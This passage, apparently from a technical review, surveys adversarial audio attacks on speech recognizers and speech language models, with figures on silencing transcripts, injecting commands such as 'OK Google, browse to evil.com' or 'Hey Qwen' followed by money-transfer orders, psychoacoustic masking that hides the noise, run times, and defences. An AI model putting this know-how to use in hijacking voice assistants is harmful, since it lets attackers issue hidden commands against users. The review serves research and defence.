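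The gain at 0.3 seconds looks much larger, but most settings had only one run, and results vary a lot between runs. Wong and Shen tested the complete goal on tiny.en twice at 0.4 seconds and 0.005, and it silenced 80% of recordings in one experiment and 99.5% in the other. On small.en, the partial goal hardly shortened the transcripts, which they attribute to the optimization not converging. The relaxed goal may help with short segments on the smallest model, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes the attack less audible.

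They also tested two defences against the complete version of the attack on tiny.en. Mu-law compression, a coarser way of storing samples that telephone systems use, didn't weaken the attack at all. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, reduced the share of recordings silenced to 37% with a cutoff of 6.5 kHz and 35% with a cutoff of 7 kHz. At both cutoffs, the model still transcribed ordinary speech about as accurately as before. A cutoff of 5.5 kHz let the attack silence 69%, even though it removes more of the segment.

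The filter might not stop an attacker who expects it. Wong and Shen computed the segment without the filter and applied the filter afterwards. An attacker who knows about the filter could include it in the optimization.

### Speech language models

Larger models need longer segments. In *Muting Whisper*, a 0.64-second segment was enough to silence models of up to 769 million parameters. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried the same method in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* on Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, two speech language models that are roughly nine or more times larger. The table gives the percentage of LibriSpeech recordings for which each model wrote nothing.

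| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 s | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 s | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 s | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

Beam search protected Granite-Speech but not Qwen2-Audio. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Granite's default settings, which favour longer outputs and so make an empty transcript less likely. When the attack didn't fully silence the model, the model sometimes invented text or repeated phrases.

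Their tests also help separate the effect of the task from that of the language, since the Whisper translation test changed both at once. On English recordings, the 3.2-second segment silenced Qwen2-Audio 99.9% of the time when the prompt asked for a transcript and 99.7% when it asked for a French translation. On another dataset, with the transcription prompt, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for English but 74% for German. At least on this model, changing the language weakened the attack more than changing the task did.

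Ma and colleagues also made silence depend on the speaker. One segment silenced Qwen2-Audio for 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another silenced 93% of Chinese recordings and no English ones, although the word error rate on English rose from 5.6% to 14.9%. Selective silencing is less precise than silencing all speech because a fixed sound has to suppress some speech while leaving the rest alone.

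### A chosen phrase followed by silence

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, computed sounds of around one second that make a model write a short chosen text, "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and then stop, whatever the speaker says next. The transcript matched this text exactly on 84% of LibriSpeech test recordings with Whisper large-v3 and 96% with the faster large-v3-turbo. On six other token-by-token models, the exact-match rate was 91% to almost 100%.

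They report this attack only for models that write token by token. A CTC model has no end-of-text token to stop it from transcribing the speech that follows. The same method could also insert a phrase at the start of a transcript and leave the rest in place. This worked on CTC models too, five of which wrote "Give me a wrong answer" before the real speech in 94% to almost 100% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well the attack preserved the remaining words, by comparing them with the model's own transcript of the unaltered recording. The word error rate was 1% to 4% for the CTC models and 10% to 21% for Whisper. With large-v3, about one word in five was wrong, even though the attack was meant to preserve them all. Whisper's token-by-token writing doesn't fully explain its higher error rate, because two models from Meta's Omnilingual family also write token by token and had error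 rates of only about 2%.

Among other defences, they suggest running a CTC decoder alongside the token-by-token one and rejecting transcripts on which the two disagree. This should catch most attacks that rely on an early end, since the CTC decoder keeps transcribing. It might not catch an inserted phrase if the attacker optimized the sound against both decoders. A low-pass filter alone is probably not enough either. They trained their sounds with random filters so that the sounds would work through a loudspeaker, and the filters' upper cutoffs ranged from 4 to 8 kHz, which includes the range that worked best for Wong and Shen.

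### Removing one word

Removing "not" from "do not open the door" would reverse the command. The attack's target is the whole sentence "do open the door", so it fails if the transcript reads "open the door" or "do open a door", even though "not" is gone.

To delete "not" from "do not open" in a CTC model's transcript, the attacker can no longer use any mixture of blanks and spaces. If the frames for "not" all become blanks, the spaces on either side remain separate, and the transcript has two spaces between "do" and "open". If they all become spaces, they merge with the neighbouring spaces into one. The attack must also preserve the letters in the rest of the sentence.

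An early end-of-text token doesn't help much either, because it removes everything after it. To remove only "not", the attacker has to make the model output "open" where it would have output "not", then "the door", and then the end-of-text token.

Deleting a word is more demanding than forcing silence because the transcript must keep the remaining words. If the recognizer already transcribes them correctly, though, the per-frame loss from 2018 is zero in their frames, so the attacker can concentrate the optimization on the word to be removed. With greedy decoding, the noise might not need to be much louder than for silence. Nobody seems to have published the minimum noise needed to remove a single word when the attacker knows the model's parameters.

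*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* reports that attacks succeeded every time in both English and German when the target was half as long as the original. This shows that an attack can shorten a transcript to a chosen text, though the paper again gives no figure for the noise.

*TransAudio* (2023) includes word deletion attacks as well as insertion and substitution. It is designed for attackers who don't have the target model's parameters, so it doesn't show how little noise a white-box attacker would need.

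The best evidence that the rest of a sentence can stay intact comes from a privacy tool in *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) that replaces words instead of deleting them. The tool finds the important words in a recording and uses a language model to generate plausible replacements. It chooses the replacement with the lowest CTC loss, turns down the original speech during that word, and adds noise only there. Against a later version of DeepSpeech, this produced the intended replacements in 95% to 96.5% of cases on three datasets. The word error rate against the full target sentence was at most 1.4%, so nearly all the other words stayed correct. The tests used only recordings that the recognizer had already transcribed accurately.

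Zhu and colleagues' changes were very loud, with an SNR of 1.8 dB on Common Voice and −12.4 dB on TIMIT, where the change had more energy than the original recording. They wanted to hide the words from human listeners as well as from the recognizer, so they had no reason to keep the noise quiet.

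## What a given distortion sounds like to listeners

A limit on distortion matters only if people can hear the added sound, and decibels are a poor guide to that. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scaled several kinds of added sound to the same average energy, mixed them into recordings, and asked 112 students to rate how noticeable the noise was from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). The average rating was 3.75 for a perturbation from the 2018 DeepSpeech attack and 3.92 for the universal sound that silences Whisper. A signal confined to 5–20 Hz, below the usual range of human hearing, averaged 1.33, close to the 1.17 for unaltered recordings. The difference may be partly due to the equipment, since ordinary headphones and loudspeakers reproduce such low frequencies weakly.

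The low-frequency signal made models answer worse but didn't make them output a chosen text. To do that, the attacker has to change the frequencies a recognizer uses for speech. People also hear these frequencies well, so the recording itself has to mask the noise.

### How masking works

Louder sounds hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression uses to discard parts of a recording that listeners wouldn't hear. Qin and colleagues used masking to work out how loud an attack's noise can be at each frequency and moment before people notice it.

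They first compute the spectrum by cutting the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and measuring the level at each frequency in decibels. They shift the scale so that the strongest frequency is at 96 dB, and measure the perturbation on the same scale.

Next they look for maskers, the peaks loud enough to hide other sounds. A masker must be louder than the frequencies on either side of it, loud enough to hear in silence, and the strongest peak within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies. Under their formula, the faintest sound audible in silence is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive.

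Each masker raises the level that other sounds must reach to be heard. For a masker of level P at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at a distance of d Bark is

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · b − s · d

The slope s is 27 dB per Bark toward lower frequencies. Toward higher frequencies it is 27 − 0.37 · (P − 40) for maskers above 40 dB, so loud sounds mask higher frequencies more than lower ones. For example, a masker of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz gives a threshold of about 72 dB at its own frequency, 59 dB at 1,165 Hz (one Bark higher) and 45 dB at 850 Hz (one Bark lower). Adding up the energies of all these thresholds and the threshold in silence gives the masking threshold θ.

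The attack then penalizes whatever exceeds the threshold:

penalty = average over frequencies of max(0, level of δ − θ)

Noise 5 dB above the threshold increases the penalty, but noise even slightly below the threshold adds nothing to it. Qin and colleagues add this penalty, weighted by α, to the loss that pushes the transcript toward the target. They raise α when the attack succeeds and lower it when the attack fails.

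Starting with the penalty on proved difficult, so the attack first computes a small perturbation much as Carlini and Wagner did, then removes the cap on its peak and turns on the penalty.

Without that cap, a perturbation can gain energy and still become harder to hear. In the example above, noise of 50 dB at 850 Hz exceeds the threshold by 5 dB, while noise of 58 dB at 1,165 Hz stays below it despite having more than six times the energy. If the model still outputs the target transcription, the optimizer can replace the first noise with the second, which makes the distortion harder to hear but worsens the SNR.

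Schönherr and colleagues' successful attacks on Kaldi had an average SNR of 21.76 dB when they allowed the noise to exceed the hearing threshold by up to 20 dB, and 19.38 dB when they allowed no excess. The stricter setting therefore produced about 1.7 times as much noise energy. But for speech, the noise exceeded the threshold by less on average with the stricter setting, although that average includes failed attacks.

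### Whether listeners notice the noise

Qin and colleagues tested their attack on 80 listeners recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each listener took part in one of three experiments and made 20 comparisons. The researchers asked listeners to use headphones and let them replay the clips.

| Answer | Original clip | Carlini–Wagner attack | Masked attack |
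|---|---|---|---|
| The clip contains background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| The original sounds more natural than this clip | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
| This clip is identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When listeners heard one clip at a time, the masked attack did nearly as well as clean speech. The difference between 19% and 23% wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size. If the listeners were split evenly, each kind of clip received at most about 170 answers, and the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, as large as the difference.

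Listeners did hear some difference in the direct comparison, which is a more sensitive test. If they guessed whenever two clips sounded the same, a score of 66% means they could tell the masked clip from the original in about a third of pairs. For the Carlini–Wagner clips, the same calculation gives about two-thirds. Listeners improved by about 3% in the second half of the test, as they learned what to listen for.

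Listeners' answers also depended on the other clips in the test. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiments with attacks designed to survive room echoes. Listeners reported noise in all of the unmasked clips, 83% of the masked ones and 6% of the clean ones. The figure for clean clips had been 19% in the first study. Qin and colleagues suggest that clean speech seemed cleaner next to obviously noisy clips. The same effect could have made the masked clips in the first study sound better alongside the Carlini–Wagner ones.

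Masking helped much less when the attack had to work despite echoes. Listeners picked out the original 89% of the time with masking and 97% of the time without it. Over-the-air attacks are still typically audible, according to *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*.

### Whether listeners understand the hidden text

Listeners can hear noise in a clip without hearing the words the attacker made the recognizer write. Schönherr and colleagues played 21 clips to each of 22 listeners over headphones in a soundproofed room and asked them to type what they heard. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for original speech and 12.61% for altered speech. None of the listeners were native English speakers, and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, so some errors were to be expected.

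No listener recovered the hidden text. The few words that matched it were common ones such as "is" and "the", which also occurred in the original sentences. Nobody recognized any words in the clips that contained only the perturbation.

This shows that the attack leaves the speech intelligible and the target hidden, but people can transcribe speech well even through audible noise. In a second test, 30 listeners rated altered clips of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100 against the original. The clips included an unlabelled copy of the original. The researchers excluded three listeners who couldn't reliably identify that copy or the noisiest version.

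The remaining listeners usually rated the original higher than the altered clips and almost always gave it 100. Attacks computed without masking scored lowest. Masked attacks came close to the original in only one of the nine sets, a birdsong recording, where they often scored above 80. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim wouldn't normally have the original for comparison.

### Allowing the noise to exceed the threshold

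Schönherr and colleagues limited how far their attacks on speech could exceed the masking threshold. Lowering this limit, λ, from 20 dB to zero raised the word error rate after 500 steps from 36.4% to 138.2%, though some attacks still succeeded at zero.

Stricter settings improved the ratings only slightly. Clips with λ at zero scored slightly better than those at 20 dB or 40 dB, but only the difference from 40 dB was significant. All the rated clips came from attacks that had succeeded within 500 steps at every setting, so they were probably easier cases than most. Schönherr and colleagues recommend raising λ when an attack fails, because running it for longer also adds noise.

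The way they enforce the limit may be part of the problem. At each step, they multiply the change at each frequency by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks to zero as the noise reaches its limit. Unlike Qin and colleagues' penalty, this doesn't reduce noise that is already too loud. Changes at one frequency can also spill into neighbouring frequencies, so some noise exceeds the threshold even with λ at zero.

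Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, where they attacked models that remove background noise from speech. They tried to turn the cleaned-up speech into a different sentence and checked the result with Whisper. When they capped the perturbation's energy, one model's word error rate against the target sentence was 20% with λ at 20 dB, 49% at 10 dB and 137% at 0 dB.

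Tightening λ from 20 dB to zero, the strictest setting, also reduced sound quality on both measures. The average SNR dropped from 12.9 to 7.9 dB, and POLQA, a computed estimate of how good the altered clip would sound to listeners, fell from 3.19 to 2.55. Makarov and colleagues didn't test the clips with listeners, but their results suggest that tightening λ can make an attack both less successful and noisier.

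### Stricter masking

The 2019 listening tests suggest that noise near the standard threshold is still sometimes audible. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) therefore lowered the threshold by 12 dB in their main experiments and 16 dB in their listening test. At each step, they reduced any noise above the threshold to that level. They also modelled masking over time, since a loud sound can hide quieter ones up to about 20 milliseconds before it and 100 milliseconds after it.

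Schwarzer and colleagues gave 15 audio researchers an ABX test, in which listeners hear clips A and B and decide which matches a third clip, X. The listeners were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference was not statistically significant, though the team acknowledges that a less conservative test might have found it significant. Results varied considerably between listeners and clips. When Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the threshold by only 8 dB, they could hear crackling themselves.

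Because the listeners, clips and questions differed, the 59% is not clearly a better result for the attacker than Qin and colleagues' 66%. The attacks behind the 59% also only had to make the denoiser's output unintelligible, which is easier than producing a chosen sentence. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried to produce a chosen sentence, they could hear at most a faint, robotic trace of it in the output. They did not test whether an attack can make a recognizer write a chosen sentence under such a strict threshold.

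### Removing inaudible sound before recognition

Eisenhofer and colleagues built Dompteur, a modified version of Kaldi, as a defence. It deletes every part of the spectrum below the masking threshold and all frequencies outside 200–7,000 Hz. They retrained Kaldi on the filtered audio so that it would learn to work without the missing parts.

Ordinary Kaldi used some inaudible sounds to transcribe speech. When Eisenhofer and colleagues filtered its input without retraining it, its word error rate on normal speech rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. The retrained version's rate was 6.10% on filtered speech.

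A setting called Φ raises the filter's threshold by a chosen number of decibels, so that the filter also removes some audible sound. The researchers attacked 50 recordings, all with the same target, using an attack that accounted for the filter. The table uses the quietest successful attack on each recording.

| Recognizer and attack | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
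| Kaldi, with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | none | no successful attacks |

The paper's main result is that attackers must add 24.33 dB more noise to fool Dompteur. This figure compares masked attacks on Kaldi with attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 12, where only two attempts succeeded. At Φ = 0, every attack succeeded with an increase of only about 5 dB. The strictest setting blocked all 50 attacks but raised the error rate on normal speech to 7.83%.

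Removing inaudible parts of a recording doesn't necessarily remove an inaudible perturbation, because the filter checks the combined level of speech and noise at each frequency. Noise that would be inaudible by itself can pass through if it is added to a loud part of the speech. Raising Φ leaves the attacker fewer places to add such noise, but also removes sound the recognizer needs.

Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online to rate six versions of each of six clips: the original, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier clip. Which version they heard accounted for about 77% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers conclude that Dompteur makes attacks clearly audible.

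That percentage overstates the evidence for the defence, because it includes the difference between the untouched original and the deliberately noisy clip, and the researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't tell those two apart. The conclusion is easy to accept at Φ = 12, where the noise had far more energy than the speech, but the overall percentage doesn't show how much worse an attack sounds at Φ = 0.

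### Recent tests of audibility

Listening studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover other kinds of attack, and their ratings are hard to compare. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents AudioShield, which alters speech to keep recognizers from transcribing private conversations. In a test with 53 listeners, its clips scored 1.35 to 1.75 points higher than those of three competing methods on a five-point scale. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) tested AudioShield with 20 listeners and describes its noise as clearly perceptible and loud enough to make the words almost unrecognizable. Both results can be right, because the 2025 score differences only measure how AudioShield compares with the other three methods.

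*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports sound quality at a specific SNR, but uses computed scores instead of listeners. At 27 dB, about four hours of altered Polish speech scored 3.0 on PESQ, which estimates perceived quality on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5. The paper describes the perturbation as a steady hiss that people may faintly hear in the pauses between words. Olivier and Raj's minimum SNR for attacks on Whisper was 3 dB higher, at 30 dB.

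To learn how audible a distortion is at a given decibel level, researchers need to play the same kind of sound to people at several levels. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) did this with ordinary speech added to videos, using 16 listeners and seven volume levels. Listeners noticed the added voice in 22.7% of ratings at a volume of 0.05, 69.6% at 0.25 and 100% at 2. If these volumes multiply the amplitude, the increase from 0.05 to 0.25 is 14 dB. Results for a noise-like perturbation could be quite different, since people may recognize a voice more easily than a faint hiss.

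None of these studies measured how audibility changes with the length of the target text. Qin and colleagues matched the target's length to that of the original transcript, and Schönherr and colleagues used the same target for every version of a clip. Eisenhofer and colleagues also kept the target fixed in their listening test, and measured only SNR when they varied the phone rate. An attacker therefore can't use the rule of about 0.1 dB per character to predict how many more characters would make a perturbation noticeable. Researchers could test this by attacking the same recordings with short, medium and long targets, keeping the quietest successful perturbation for each, and comparing the results with the originals in an ABX test.

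## How long the optimization takes

Computing a targeted perturbation can take anywhere from seconds to days. The usual figure for DeepSpeech, about an hour per recording, comes from the 2018 paper and combines three quantities:

time per example = steps × time per step ÷ examples computed together

In each step, the computer runs the recording through the recognizer to get the loss, works backward to get the gradient, and adjusts the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps on one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti. If the hour they reported covers all 5,000 steps, each step took about 0.7 seconds. At that pace, the 20,000 steps they used for music would take four hours.

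A single short clip leaves much of a graphics card idle, so Carlini and Wagner computed ten examples at once. They say this reduced the time to a few minutes each, which fits an hour divided by ten. Because of problems with their implementation, they then had to fine-tune each example individually, and they don't say how long that took. Batching helps only an attacker who wants many altered recordings, because a single one still takes the full hour.

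### Why one step isn't enough

Against image classifiers, a single step can be enough. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and changes every value of the input by the same amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the loss:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ℓ(x, t))

The method relies on the loss being nearly linear around the original input. If gᵢ is the gradient at sample i, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by about Σᵢ gᵢ · δᵢ. When no sample may change by more than ε, moving each one by ε against its gradient lowers the loss the most, by ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|. A second of audio has 16,000 samples, so even tiny changes can add up to a large drop, as long as the gradient stays the same along the way.

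In Carlini and Wagner's test of a single-step attack on DeepSpeech, the loss soon levelled off because the gradient changes as the audio is altered. The target transcript appeared only when the loss was below 10, which the single step never reached. They attribute this to the preprocessing and the many rounds of the recurrent network, which together make the output a highly non-linear function of the audio samples.

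A loss of 10 is a strict requirement, even though it means the model gives the target a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. That probability is a product over all the frames. In a three-second clip of 150 frames, an alignment has a loss of about 10 when each of its symbols has a probability of 0.935. Nearly every frame has to favour the right symbol before the target appears.

A single step can still make a transcript wrong, because almost any error is enough. Carlini and Wagner used a single step this way, although iterative attacks caused errors with less distortion. Taking only a few steps isn't a good compromise either. *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (2020) reports that an iterative attack becomes much weaker when it must finish within a tight time limit.

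### Reaching the target and making it quieter

The first perturbation that works is usually louder than it needs to be, and much of the computing time goes into making it quieter. The hour that Carlini and Wagner report includes both stages, and they don't say how long it took to find the first working perturbation.

Qin and colleagues give separate step counts for the two stages of their attack on Lingvo. The attack uses the first 1,000 steps to search for a small perturbation that works and another 4,000 to push the noise below the masking threshold, so at least four-fifths of the steps go to hiding the noise. The first stage also makes the noise quieter. It starts by capping the perturbation at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, checks the transcript every ten steps, and lowers the cap by at least 20% after each success. Lowering the cap from 2,000 to below 282, which is −31 dB for a source that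 peaks at 10,000, takes at most nine reductions, or 90 steps if every check succeeds.

Qin and colleagues' attack for simulated rooms needed far more steps. The version that also tried to hide the noise took 16,000, in four stages of 2,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 6,000. They don't report run times for any of these attacks.

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* gives the clearest measurement in hours. The attack starts with no penalty for audible noise and raises the penalty's weight each time the transcript matches the target in all of more than 700 simulated rooms. The first match took 1.0 hour, and reaching a weight of 0.15 took 11.5 hours. In three other set-ups, each without one of the simulated distortions, reaching 0.15 took about 4 to 10 times as long as the first match.

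The attack was supposed to continue until the weight reached 1, but the number of steps grew exponentially with the weight. The researcher stopped after 10,000 steps, which took just over two days. Each step took about 17 seconds because it ran the recording through every room, at about 0.025 seconds per room. Even at a weight of 0.15, listeners could hear the perturbation as noise.

The attack also worked better through a real loudspeaker after the extra ten hours. The perturbation from the first match never produced the exact target in ten attempts, while the one from 11.5 hours produced it four times. The researcher had expected the masking penalty to make the attack less reliable. The longer optimization may partly explain the opposite result, since it added roughly 2,000 steps in which the perturbation had to work in hundreds of rooms.

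In some attacks, each additional step can add noise. Schönherr and colleagues used a fixed 500 steps against Kaldi. With a 20 dB allowance, doubling the steps to 1,000 reduced errors on speech but raised the average excess over the masking threshold from 5.49 to 6.46 dB. They recommend stopping at 500.

Those 500 steps took less than two minutes for ten seconds of audio on a six-core desktop processor without a graphics card, or under 0.24 seconds per step, a third of Carlini and Wagner's figure. Schönherr and colleagues attribute their speed to computing gradients through the preprocessing, but Carlini and Wagner did that too. Kaldi's network may just need less computation than DeepSpeech's.

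In a separate test, Schönherr and colleagues checked the transcript every 100 steps and stopped at the first exact match, or after 5,000 steps. Most attacks succeeded well before the limit. Out of 100 attempts per setting, the number of failures ranged from two, for speech with an allowance of 40 dB, to nine, for music with no allowance. For a ten-second clip, a failed attempt would take up to 20 minutes.

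### Changing a fraction of the samples

Several researchers have tried to save time by changing less of the recording. In *Towards Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Wan and Ding (2019) changed only a randomly chosen 30% of a clip's samples. Once the transcript was one character away from the target, such as "warld" for "world", their attack located the stretch of audio that produced the wrong character and gave changes there more weight.

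With three short commands as targets, Liu and colleagues' attack took 257 to 276 seconds per example on the same model of graphics card that Carlini and Wagner used. The perturbations were also quieter, at −36 to −42 dB. Liu and colleagues describe their attack as more than 13 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack.

Much of this speed-up probably comes from stopping earlier. Liu and colleagues seem to have taken the hour from the 2018 paper instead of timing the older attack themselves. That hour includes repeatedly lowering the cap on the noise, whereas their own attack, as they describe it, ends when the transcript matches the target. At 0.7 seconds per step, 273 seconds would allow only about 380 steps.

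Their own results suggest that the sampling itself saved little or no time. They tested three fractions with four loss functions each:

| Share of samples changed | Average time | Success rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 275 s | 64–75% | about −27 dB |
| 15% | 257 s | 94–100% | −35 to −36 dB |
| 30% | 266 s | 99–100% | −40 to −42 dB |

Changing one-sixth as many samples didn't make the attack faster, and it made the noise louder and the attack less reliable. The lack of speedup makes sense because the recognizer still has to process the whole clip in both directions at every step, however many samples the attacker can change. The paper doesn't report a run that changes all the samples and stops at the same point, which a fair test of the method would also include. The extra weight on the last wrong character may well save steps, but Liu and colleagues didn't time it separately.

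In tests on clips of one to seven seconds, the optimization time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Running less audio through the recognizer should therefore save time, even though changing fewer samples doesn't.

### Processing only the opening

FAAG, the attack by Miao and colleagues that alters only the start of a clip, runs only that part through DeepSpeech during the optimization. The table gives the times from their comparison of FAAG with the 2018 attack, using 100 clips and 1,000 steps for each.

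| Target | Share of clip processed | Whole clip, time per example | FAAG, time per example | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call john | 30% | 42 s | 11 s | 75% |
| call john smith | 46% | 42 s | 16 s | 63% |
| call john smith and david | 70% | 43 s | 25 s | 43% |

The paper's reported time saving of about 60% therefore depends on the length of the target. A target as long as the original sentence would need the whole clip, and FAAG would save no time. Miao and colleagues combined FAAG with Yakura and Sakuma's attack for loudspeakers. The target, "call nine one one", needed 64% of the clip on average, and the time fell by 30%.

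The paper's times for single files appear to cover ten runs each. For one recording, it lists 2 minutes 25 seconds with FAAG and 6 minutes 3 seconds for the whole clip. Miao and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, and their introduction gives around two minutes for ten examples. Dividing the listed times by ten gives about 15 and 36 seconds, close to the averages from the 100-clip test.

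An attacker may have to wait longer than these times for a single example. Miao and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of the 2018 attack in 36 to 43 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds per step. In the original paper, each step took 0.7 seconds on a graphics card of the same generation, but Carlini and Wagner ran ten examples at once, which works out at about 0.07 seconds per example and step. Miao and colleagues may also have run several examples together, which would account for most of the gap. If the ten runs did share the card, one example alone could take much longer than 15 seconds. A newer version of DeepSpeech and shorter clips could also explain part of the difference.

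On a 16-core processor without a graphics card, ten runs took 26 minutes with FAAG and 60 or 70 minutes with an attack on the whole clip (the paper gives both figures). Using a graphics card made each attack roughly ten times as fast, while FAAG made it about two and a half times as fast on either kind of hardware.

Some of the speed also comes from accepting a less exact or louder result. Many of the attacks hadn't reached their targets after 1,000 steps, and FAAG's perturbations were apparently louder than those computed for the whole clip. The short run limits how quiet the perturbation can become. The attack can lower its cap on amplitude only once every 100 steps, by 20% each time, so 1,000 steps allow at most ten reductions, or about 19 dB in total.

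The next table puts the run times side by side. The times per step for DeepSpeech and Kaldi follow from the reported totals.

| Attack and recognizer | Hardware | Steps | Time per example | Time per step | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | GTX 1080 Ti | up to 5,000 | 1 hour alone, about 6 minutes in a batch of ten | 0.7 s alone | when it finds no quieter solution, or at the limit |
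| Schönherr and colleagues, Kaldi | 6-core processor | 500 | under 2 minutes for a 10-second clip | under 0.24 s | after a fixed number of steps |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSpeech | GTX 1080 Ti | not reported | 4.3–4.6 minutes | not reported | when the transcript matches |
| Miao and colleagues, whole clip, DeepSpeech | Titan Xp | 1,000 | 36–43 seconds | 0.04 s | after a fixed number of steps |
| Miao and colleagues, FAAG, DeepSpeech | Titan Xp | 1,000 | 11–25 seconds | 0.01–0.025 s | after a fixed number of steps |
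| Over-the-air attack, wav2vec 2.0 | unnamed graphics card | about 2,400 | 11.5 hours | 17 s | at a masking weight of 0.15 |

### Current recognizers and speech language models

Attacks on newer models use about as many steps as the 2018 attack, but few papers report how long they take to run. Pizarro and colleagues used 4,000 steps against twelve English models. On ten of them, the attack produced the exact target for all 100 recordings. It succeeded for 99% of recordings on another model and 92% on the last, a version of Whisper. In another test, they used 1,000 steps to compute perturbations that worked at three levels of numerical precision. Each of those steps needs three runs through the recognizer, so the total computation is closer to that of 3,000 ordinary steps.

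In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 steps to optimize each attack on the speech language model Qwen2-Audio. They computed standalone noise clips of two or four seconds, rather than altering existing recordings, to make the model write "Hey Qwen", alone or followed by a command to delete calendar events or send money. They tried each target with both clip lengths and two loudness limits, sampling ten outputs each time, and every output matched the target exactly. Because they always ran all 5,000 steps, the results don't show how early the attack first succeeded.

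In models that write token by token, computing the loss is faster than checking whether the attack works. The attacker knows the target text and can supply the correct preceding tokens at every position, so one run of the decoder gives the probabilities of all the target tokens. Checking for success requires the model to write its own transcription one token at a time. Doing this every ten steps, as Qin and colleagues did, could therefore add noticeably to the run time for long targets.

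FAAG's time saving probably wouldn't carry over to Whisper either. Whisper pads its input to 30 seconds, so its encoder does as much work on a one-second opening as on the whole recording. The same is true of speech language models that keep Whisper's encoder and padding.

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) takes 50 steps and about ten seconds per recording, or 2.8 hours of computing for around 1,000 recordings. It computes its changes on one model and then tests them on others, so its speed is weak evidence of how long a white-box attacker needs to force an exact sentence.

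These figures don't show whether a modern recognizer takes more or less time to attack than DeepSpeech did. Larger models need more computing per step, but current hardware is much faster. To find out, researchers could run the 2018 attack on Whisper and DeepSpeech, using the same graphics card and clips, and record the time to the first exact match and the time to a given level of noise.

### Doing the work in advance

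An attacker who wants to alter live speech can't wait even ten seconds. *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* therefore uses a generator, a second neural network that takes a recording and outputs a perturbation. The attacker trains the generator beforehand on many recordings, so perturbing a new one takes a single forward pass instead of repeated gradient steps.

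One pass through the generator can work here even though one gradient step fails. The gradient step uses only the slope of the loss at the original recording, while the generator has learned which perturbations succeed from many rounds of optimization that the attacker ran in advance.

According to the paper, a targeted generator of this kind normally works for only one target class, so the attacker has to train another for each new target. This may be acceptable for a system that sorts sounds into a few categories, but in transcription every sentence is a separate target. No published generator seems able to alter any given recording so that a current recognizer transcribes it exactly as whatever sentence the attacker chooses.

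A universal perturbation needs no new computation for each recording, because the attacker adds the same sound to all of them. Ziv and colleagues made one for each of three targets on Qwen2-Audio: "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data". For each target, they synthesized speech and ran it through the model's audio encoder. They then looked for a single perturbation that made the encoder's output for other recordings point in the same direction, frame by frame, as its output for the synthesized speech.

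Optimizing a universal perturbation took 30,000 iterations per target, with 64 recordings contributing to each update. If every iteration was a full update, that is 1.92 million runs through the encoder, as many as in 384 separate attacks of 5,000 steps each. An attacker with fewer recordings might do better to attack them one at a time, although the break-even point is somewhat below 384 because the universal optimization skips the language model. The universal perturbations were also less reliable, with average success rates across the test datasets of 72.8% to 92.6%, depending on the target.

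## Rounding to 16 bits, clipping and numerical precision

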